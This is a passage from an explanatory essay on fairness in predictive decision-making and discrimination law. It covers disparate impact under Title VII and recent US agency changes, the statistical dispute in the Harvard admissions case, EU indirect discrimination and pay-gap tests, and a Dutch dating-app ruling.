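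The parental-leave case shows a weakness in each view. A woman who has no children, and never will, has lost nothing to unfair childcare duties. If the employer rejects her because of the statistics, it is hard to identify an injustice to her personally that the employer has compounded. Eidelson's view avoids this difficulty because the policy keeps women out of work whatever their individual histories. But his view gives little reason to object to the same policy at a small bakery whose hiring barely affects the wider pattern, even though a woman the bakery rejects because of the statistics seems to have a complaint.

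### Less accurate predictions for people with less history

Injustice can also leave a decision-maker knowing less about some people. If banks refused to lend to a group for decades, its members have short credit histories, and a program will be less able to distinguish the reliable borrowers from the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and could be improved without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. Using such a model reinforces structures of injustice, especially when past injustice caused the lower accuracy.

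The bank could follow this principle by collecting records of rent payments, for example, which would reveal reliable tenants who have never had a loan. Even someone who thinks that ability to repay justifies every difference in lending should welcome this. But the principle doesn't apply to the college at the start of this section, whose test is equally accurate for both groups. More accurate predictions would only confirm that the city's schools had left group b behind.

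### Looking beyond the decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the usual approach, which he calls formal fairness, mistakenly examines the decision alone. A college satisfies formal fairness by judging everyone accurately on grades and test scores, but if the races have had unequal schooling, the college will keep reproducing racial inequality. Green instead proposes substantive fairness, which means examining social hierarchies and whether a reform would weaken them. He recommends reducing both the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm to people it goes against.

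In a bail court, the second recommendation might mean responding to a high-risk score with transport to the hearing or help with an addiction instead of jail. Green presents this approach as a way to escape the conflict between separation and sufficiency. The conflict remains, but a mistaken high score does much less harm when it leads to a lift to court than when it leads to jail. The college has less room to do this because its places are limited and it must turn some applicants away.

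### Who should repair the damage

An employer may reply that it didn't run the schools and needs people who can do the work now. If it ignores a real difference in skill, it may lose business to competitors that don't. It may also argue that the burden of an injustice should fall on those who caused it or on the public, not on whichever firm happens to receive the application.

This is a good reply to the claim that each employer must undo the whole history behind its applicants' skills, but a weaker one to Hellman. A duty not to compound an injustice concerns the employer's own reasons for acting and doesn't require it to repair what others did. Some employers also can't make the reply honestly. The car businesses in the hiring experiment favoured white applicants for first jobs. If such a firm later rejects Black applicants for lack of experience, it is relying on a disadvantage it helped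 create. Courts face a related problem when the accused employer produced the performance ratings.

The reply also leaves a gap in responsibility. *Towards a Conception of Systemic Discrimination* (Blog of the APA, 2026) observes that most countries' discrimination laws target individual acts and perpetrators. If the school isn't responsible for the hiring decision and the employer isn't responsible for the schooling, the people with the worse schooling have nobody to sue. That is a strong argument for giving the main duty of repair to governments, which can spread the cost and often caused part of the harm.

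Ignoring real differences may also hurt the people it is meant to help. Given the borrowers' values in the German credit example, a loan does more good than a refusal only if the chance of repayment is above about 31%. If unfair childcare costs lower a woman's chance from 90% to 80%, she still gains from being treated like a man with a 90% chance, and the bank bears most of the risk. If they lower it to 25%, a loan would leave her worse off on average. The objection holds only in the second case, so a bank that raises it should have figures to support it.

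### Drop the variable, compensate, or change the conditions

Dropping the variable makes most sense when it adds little information about what the decision requires, as with Duke Power's diplomas. It can also be right to drop a variable that predicts something real, if the difference is small or quick to remedy. An employer whose new staff can learn a skill in two weeks has little reason to reject people whose schools didn't teach it. But dropping one variable may not be enough, because an employer that stops asking about experience and relies more on references from former managers will still put the same people at a disadvantage.

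Where mistakes are dangerous, the decision-maker has to keep the variable. An airline can't overlook a pilot's poor training, however unfair the reasons for it. Keeping the variable is also right when ignoring it would harm the applicant, as with the loan at 25%. The people who lose still have a claim to compensation, such as a paid preparatory year for applicants who narrowly miss a college place. This response is defensible only if somebody actually provides the compensation, and a college doesn't do that by keeping its test and hoping the city will fund better schools.

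Changing the conditions deals with the cause, and the evidence offers some guidance on where to start. The hiring experiment points to first jobs, particularly in places with a moderate number of vacancies, while Carneiro and colleagues point to the years before school. A selection rule can sometimes change the trait too. Bohren and colleagues cite a study of French chess, where teams had to include a minimum number of female players. Female players then improved in France but not in other countries, presumably because clubs now had a reason to train them. Anyone who opposed the quota because women played less well would have assumed that the difference was fixed, when the quota helped to reduce it.

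The drawback is that these changes take time. A child who starts a preschool programme at three won't apply for a job for about fifteen years, and the programme does nothing for an adult who is applying today. Governments can work on improving the conditions while employers and colleges decide what to do about present applicants. An institution that controls the conditions itself has less excuse for waiting. An employer worried about women's longer parental leave could begin by offering fathers the same leave and making sure that those who take it don't lose promotions.

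## How laws and courts decide which grounds count

Discrimination laws rarely list the variables that justify a difference. When a court judges a diploma requirement or a credit score, it usually lets the decision-maker propose a J. The law then specifies who must prove that this J is good enough and how strong the proof must be.

### Disparate impact in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American lawyers speak of disparate treatment when an employer treats people differently because of their group. They speak of disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in the Duke Power case in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal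 Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes three steps in a claim:

1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

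The opening comparison does not adjust for any justified variable. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973 would have fallen just short of that threshold, with rates of 35% for women and 44% for men. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, warn against treating the four-fifths rule as a rigid definition. If an employer hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the women's rate is only two-thirds of the men's, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal.

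The employer raises J as a defence, and the burden of proof decides the close cases. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court required employees to prove that the employer's justification failed. Congress reversed that rule in 1991, so an employer now loses if nobody can tell whether its test predicts good work. Congress kept the Court's requirement that employees identify the practice responsible for a disparity. The nonwhite workers in *Wards Cove*, who worked at an Alaskan salmon cannery, had shown only that better jobs there went mostly to white people.

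Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, also from 1978, an employer can defend a test by showing that scores predict performance, that the test is a fair sample of the work, or that it measures a trait that matters for the job. The Guidelines list 34, 19 and 25 essential items of documentation for these studies, respectively. One of these items is any adjustment for imperfect reliability, so an employer has to deal openly with the difference between W and J. A study can still go wrong if it checks test scores against biased ratings from supervisors.

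A better measure can also serve as the less discriminatory alternative, as when a health-care program predicts chronic conditions instead of costs.

### What federal agencies have changed

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, whose stated goal is to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights). The order required agencies to give such cases low priority and to begin removing the relevant regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close most pending disparate-impact investigations by the end of September, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

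The changes have gone furthest under Title VI, which covers discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, so agencies could remove it by amending their own regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) did so on 10 December 2025, followed by the Department of Commerce (2026) in April and the Department of the Interior (2026) in May. The Department of Transportation issued its rule in June (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026) and the health department in July (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). The Department of Education also announced a similar step in July (Gibson Dunn, *DEI Task Force Update*, 2026).

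The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided that the law on equal access to credit doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. Under its final rule, lenders will face claims only where emails or other evidence show intentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*.

The EEOC has also moved to stop collecting evidence that such claims need. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex and race of their workers in ten broad job categories. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports, according to Greene (2026) in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. It argued that the reports burdened employers and weren't needed to enforce the law. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories,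 as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It also plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines. The official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Title VII remains in force, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims in court, and an agency's opinion doesn't bind the judge. California, Illinois and New Jersey are among the states with their own laws against unjustified disparate impact in employment. An employer that drops its validation studies because the EEOC has lost interest in disparate impact could still lose a private lawsuit.

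### How necessary is business necessity?

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that would change how courts read the statute. The office argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the Constitution doesn't allow the government to encourage. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done best. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

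The lawyers would remove this pressure by treating aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements as job-related unless they have no plausible connection with the work. Disparate impact would then be a way of detecting probable intent. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders disagree. They point out that the Supreme Court has enforced both parts of Title VII for years without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed.

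The proposed standard would excuse a great deal of bad measurement, although the worry about quotas is reasonable, especially for a small employer that can't afford a validation study. The lawyers would presume that requiring a high-school diploma is job-related, even though the Supreme Court struck down that requirement at Duke Power. They answer that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, so the risk of intentional discrimination was serious. By that reasoning, a company with the same diploma rule and a cleaner history would probably win.

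### Harvard's personal rating

Statistics can still matter when a court is looking for intent. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that a large disparity an employer can't explain can be circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination. Explaining a disparity requires choosing control variables, and the litigation over Harvard's admissions shows how much the explanation can depend on one of them.

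Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued Harvard in 2014. Among other things, it alleged that Harvard intentionally held Asian American applicants to a higher standard than white applicants. Harvard's admissions officers rated applicants on academics, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities such as courage and kindness. Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants on average, but lower personal ratings.

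The group's expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, left the personal rating out of his preferred model, while Harvard's, the economist David Card, included it. Arcidiacono later published his estimates with Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022).

| Model | Personal rating | Estimated effect of being Asian American rather than white |
|---|---|---|
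| Card's | Included | Chance of admission 0.08 percentage points lower, not distinguishable from zero |
| Card's | Left out | 0.34 points lower, statistically significant |
| Arcidiacono's | Left out | Admission rate would be 19% higher without the penalty |
| Arcidiacono's | Included | Penalty shrinks by less than half |

Harvard admitted roughly 6% of applicants, so 0.34 percentage points is about a twentieth of an applicant's chances. The two economists' models also covered different applicants. Arcidiacono excluded recruited athletes, the children of alumni and staff, and applicants on the dean's special list, because Harvard judged them differently. Card included them because they competed for the same places, and he controlled for additional variables such as parents' occupations.

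Arcidiacono argued that the personal rating could contain the bias the court was looking for, because Harvard's admissions officers had assigned it. Controlling for it would then cause included-variable bias. Race still predicted the rating after he adjusted for many other features of the application. Alumni interviewers gave Asian American and white applicants similar personal ratings, but the admissions officers, who had usually not met the applicants, did not.

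Card replied that the personal rating summarised information from essays, references and interviews that the other variables didn't capture, and that leaving it out would cause omitted-variable bias. He also applied Arcidiacono's method to the academic rating, where Asian Americans had an unexplained advantage. If every unexplained difference in a rating were bias, Harvard's admissions officers would have been biased in favour of Asian Americans on academics. It seems more likely that the data lacked some relevant information, which could also explain the difference in the personal rating.

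Both arguments are good, and the right estimate could lie between theirs. Suppose a fraction f of what the personal rating explains is bias and the rest reflects real differences between applicants. As a rough approximation, Card's figures then give

penalty = 0.08 + 0.26 × f percentage points.

If f is one-half, the penalty is 0.21 points. The admissions records don't contain enough information to determine f or α, the share of a recorded gap that is real.

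Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She considered models with and without the personal rating reasonable and informative, and found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. She didn't entirely rule out implicit bias, but thought some of the difference in personal ratings might come from what teachers and school counsellors wrote in their references. That would clear Harvard's officers of intent, but it wouldn't show that the applicants' personal qualities differed, because a fair reader can pass on bias in the references, as in the experiment with recommendation letters.

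An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020, including the decision to give weight to Card's model. The Supreme Court reversed it in 2023 because Harvard considered race at all, without deciding whether the personal rating belonged in the model. The majority cited a finding that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. That figure compares Harvard's policy with one that ignored every applicant's race, so it doesn't measure bias in the personal rating.

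### Objective justification in the European Union

European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is hard to justify, from indirect discrimination. A practice discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it has an objective justification. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that hires only people taller than 180 cm. The company would have to prove that the rule serves a legitimate aim, that it helps to achieve that aim, and that a less harmful measure would not achieve it. If staff need to reach high shelves, the defence might fail because the company could provide a stepladder.

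The courts have not fixed how large a disadvantage must be to count or how to measure it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call this approach "contextual equality" and think its flexibility is deliberate and useful. They also warn that companies that design automated systems can pick whichever fairness measure makes them look best. They therefore propose giving courts a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point.

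The calculation begins with everyone who has the same value of J. For women, it is

disparity(j) = women's share of those rejected − women's share of those accepted.

The overall figure averages these disparities, weighting each value of J by the number of people who have it. Applied to the invented university with two programmes, it gives these results in percentage points:

| | Without bias | With bias |
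|---|---|---|
| All applicants together | 14.3 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 0 | 11.3 |
| Computer science | 0 | 6.5 |
| Conditional demographic disparity | 0 | 8.9 |

A judge who accepts programme as a justification would use the last row, and one who rejects it would use the first. Wachter and colleagues want judges to keep that choice, which a programmer would take from them by building one J into a system.

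The statistic depends on how selective a programme is and how many women apply, as well as on the gap in admission rates. The biased university admits women 10 percentage points less often than men in both programmes, but the disparity is larger in medicine. Disparities in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so a court should see the figure for each programme too.

### The 5% test for pay

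The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 is more specific about both J and the size of the gap. It compares men and women who do the same work or work of equal value. Employers must judge value by skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, along with any other factors relevant to the job, and must not undervalue soft skills. An employer has to carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three things are true:

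- average pay differs between men and women by at least 5% in some category of workers;
- the employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria;
- the employer has not corrected the difference within six months of reporting it.

Suppose men in a category earn €4,000 a month on average and women €3,760, a gap of 6%. If seniority explains 2 percentage points of that gap, 4 remain unexplained. It isn't obvious whether the employer avoids the assessment because 4% is below the threshold, or must justify the whole 6%. Whichever reading courts adopt, the employer has to provide the explanation.

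The threshold does not account for chance. If individual pay within a category has a standard deviation of 15%, an even-handed employer with ten men and ten women would show a gap of 5% or more nearly half the time. With 200 of each, that would almost never happen. A false alarm leads to an inquiry rather than a fine, which makes a crude threshold easier to defend.

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law, and progress has been uneven. Poland introduced rules on pay information for job applicants in December 2025 but left pay reporting to later legislation. The Dutch government planned for its law to take effect only in January 2027. Under the directive, employers with at least 150 workers must file their first pay reports by June 2027, so by late 2026 there was little practical experience of the 5% test.

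### Allowing for errors in a prediction

British law on indirect discrimination, like the EU's, lets an employer or lender defend a practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence, even if the protected characteristic helps to predict risk. There are exceptions, such as the use of age in pricing financial services. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that a lender's legal responsibility should depend on whether an estimated difference in risk is real or comes from the lender's model.

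They define a person's estimation error as estimated risk minus true risk. Their criterion, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same in every group among people with the same legitimate characteristics:

E(error | J = j, G = a) = E(error | J = j, G = b).

The criterion can disagree with conditional statistical parity. Suppose two groups of borrowers have the same incomes and debts:

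| True risk, group a and group b | Estimated risk, group a and group b | Equal estimates? | Equal errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 10% and 15% | No | No |
| 10% and 15% | 10% and 15% | No | Yes |
| 10% and 15% | 12% and 12% | Yes | No |

In the last row, the model overestimates group a's risk by 2 points and underestimates group b's by 3. Equal estimates hide these errors.

Nobody can observe one person's true risk, but a lender can compare a group's average estimated risk with the share of the group that later defaults. This check fails if the lender has no outcomes for the people it refused, or if the recorded outcomes are biased. For biased outcomes, Sargeant and Magnusson add the condition that the distance between the chance of the recorded outcome and the chance of the real one should not differ between groups. The criterion can't detect a model that overestimates everybody's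 risk by the same amount.

They test their approach on a Finnish case about credit for online purchases. A bank scored applicants by how common bad credit was among people of their sex, first language, age and place of residence. It refused one man credit without asking about his income. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim but rejected the means. The bank should have looked at the man's own income, debts and employment. It had no evidence that where he lived was related to his ability to repay, and he would have received the credit if he had been a woman.

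The decision is convincing, but it fits the formula less neatly than Sargeant and Magnusson suggest. They leave sex out of the true model of risk because the law forbids its use, and they infer an estimation error from the tribunal's view that language groups should not differ in creditworthiness. But sex may still predict risk even when the law stops a bank from using it. Courts should ask separately what is true and what a bank may act on, since new data could change one answer without affecting the other.

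### A dating app and its users' preferences

The Dutch dating app Breeze raised a harder problem, because its J might have been other users' prejudice. The app shows each user a few profiles a day, favouring those likely to lead to a match. Its users were mostly white, and the company suspected that many preferred people of their own ethnicity and that the algorithm therefore showed non-white users less often. Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to change this.

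de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024), in *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*, analyse the Institute's advisory decision of September 2023. The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without measuring anything, found indirect discrimination, and concluded that the company was required, and not merely allowed, to prevent it. It didn't regard the correction as positive discrimination, because non-white users would gain a more equal position rather than a privileged one. Breeze offered no objective justification, so the Institute never examined whether one existed.

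Breeze might have been able to justify its algorithm. Finding matches is a plausible aim, and the algorithm probably helps. The difficult question would have been whether another algorithm could find matches with less harm to non-white users. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider conditional parity as a test, with activity on the app as the justified variable. People who stop using the app after one successful date have no reason to complain if it shows their profiles less often.

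Popularity is a more doubtful J. The Institute said that users may have ethnic preferences but that Breeze may not amplify them. Suppose users like 10% of the white profiles they see and 8% of the non-white ones. An app that showed white and non-white profiles in a ratio of 10 to 8 would reproduce the preference, while one that always chose the most likely match might show almost no non-white profiles. The Institute's wording clearly rules out the second app, but it is unclear whether the first is allowed.

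Measuring the problem is difficult too, because European data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity. Users can consent to it, but those who do may not be typical. The EU's AI Act allows developers to use such data to correct bias in high-risk systems, but these don't include dating apps. One partial remedy that needs no data on ethnicity is to require an app that recommends one user to another to also recommend the second to the first. This limits how often the app can show the most popular users, but doesn't guarantee that it will show the least popular ones.

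### Bad measures and unjust histories

The legal systems differ more in how they treat a bad measure than in how they treat an accurate measure of an unjust difference.

| Legal approach | A poor measure of J | An accurate J that injustice has shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII with the 1978 Guidelines | Employer has to validate it | Allowed if necessary and no equally effective alternative exists |
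| Title VII as the Justice Department now reads it | Allowed if plausibly related to the job | Allowed, with a stronger argument that outsiders caused the gap |
| EU and UK indirect discrimination | Fails if it doesn't serve the aim | Allowed if proportionate, after weighing the harm |
| EU pay directive | Employer needs objective, gender-neutral criteria | Allowed if it meets those criteria |

In the United States, the EEOC's regulations on affirmative action told employers to consider how discrimination by other people or institutions affected their own practices. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this unlawful because, in its view, a claim should cover only disparities that the employer's practice causes. But causes are hard to separate. If bad schools leave fewer Black applicants with diplomas, and an employer then requires a diploma, both the schools and the employer contribute to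 the hiring gap.

European courts have more room to consider history, since proportionality involves weighing a rule's aim against its harm. Wachter and colleagues note that the seriousness of discrimination can depend on whether it reflects systemic injustice in the country concerned. Courts may still accept a variable despite its history. In *Cadman* (2006), a British health and safety inspector challenged a pay system that rewarded length of service, which put women at a disadvantage because they more often had shorter careers. The European Court of Justice held that employers may generally reward service without proving its value for each job, because experience usually helps people work better, unless a worker raises serious doubts about whether it does so in the job concerned. A woman whose career was shorter because she looked after children can therefore challenge the value of experience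 in her job, but the reason for her shorter career doesn't by itself defeat the rule.
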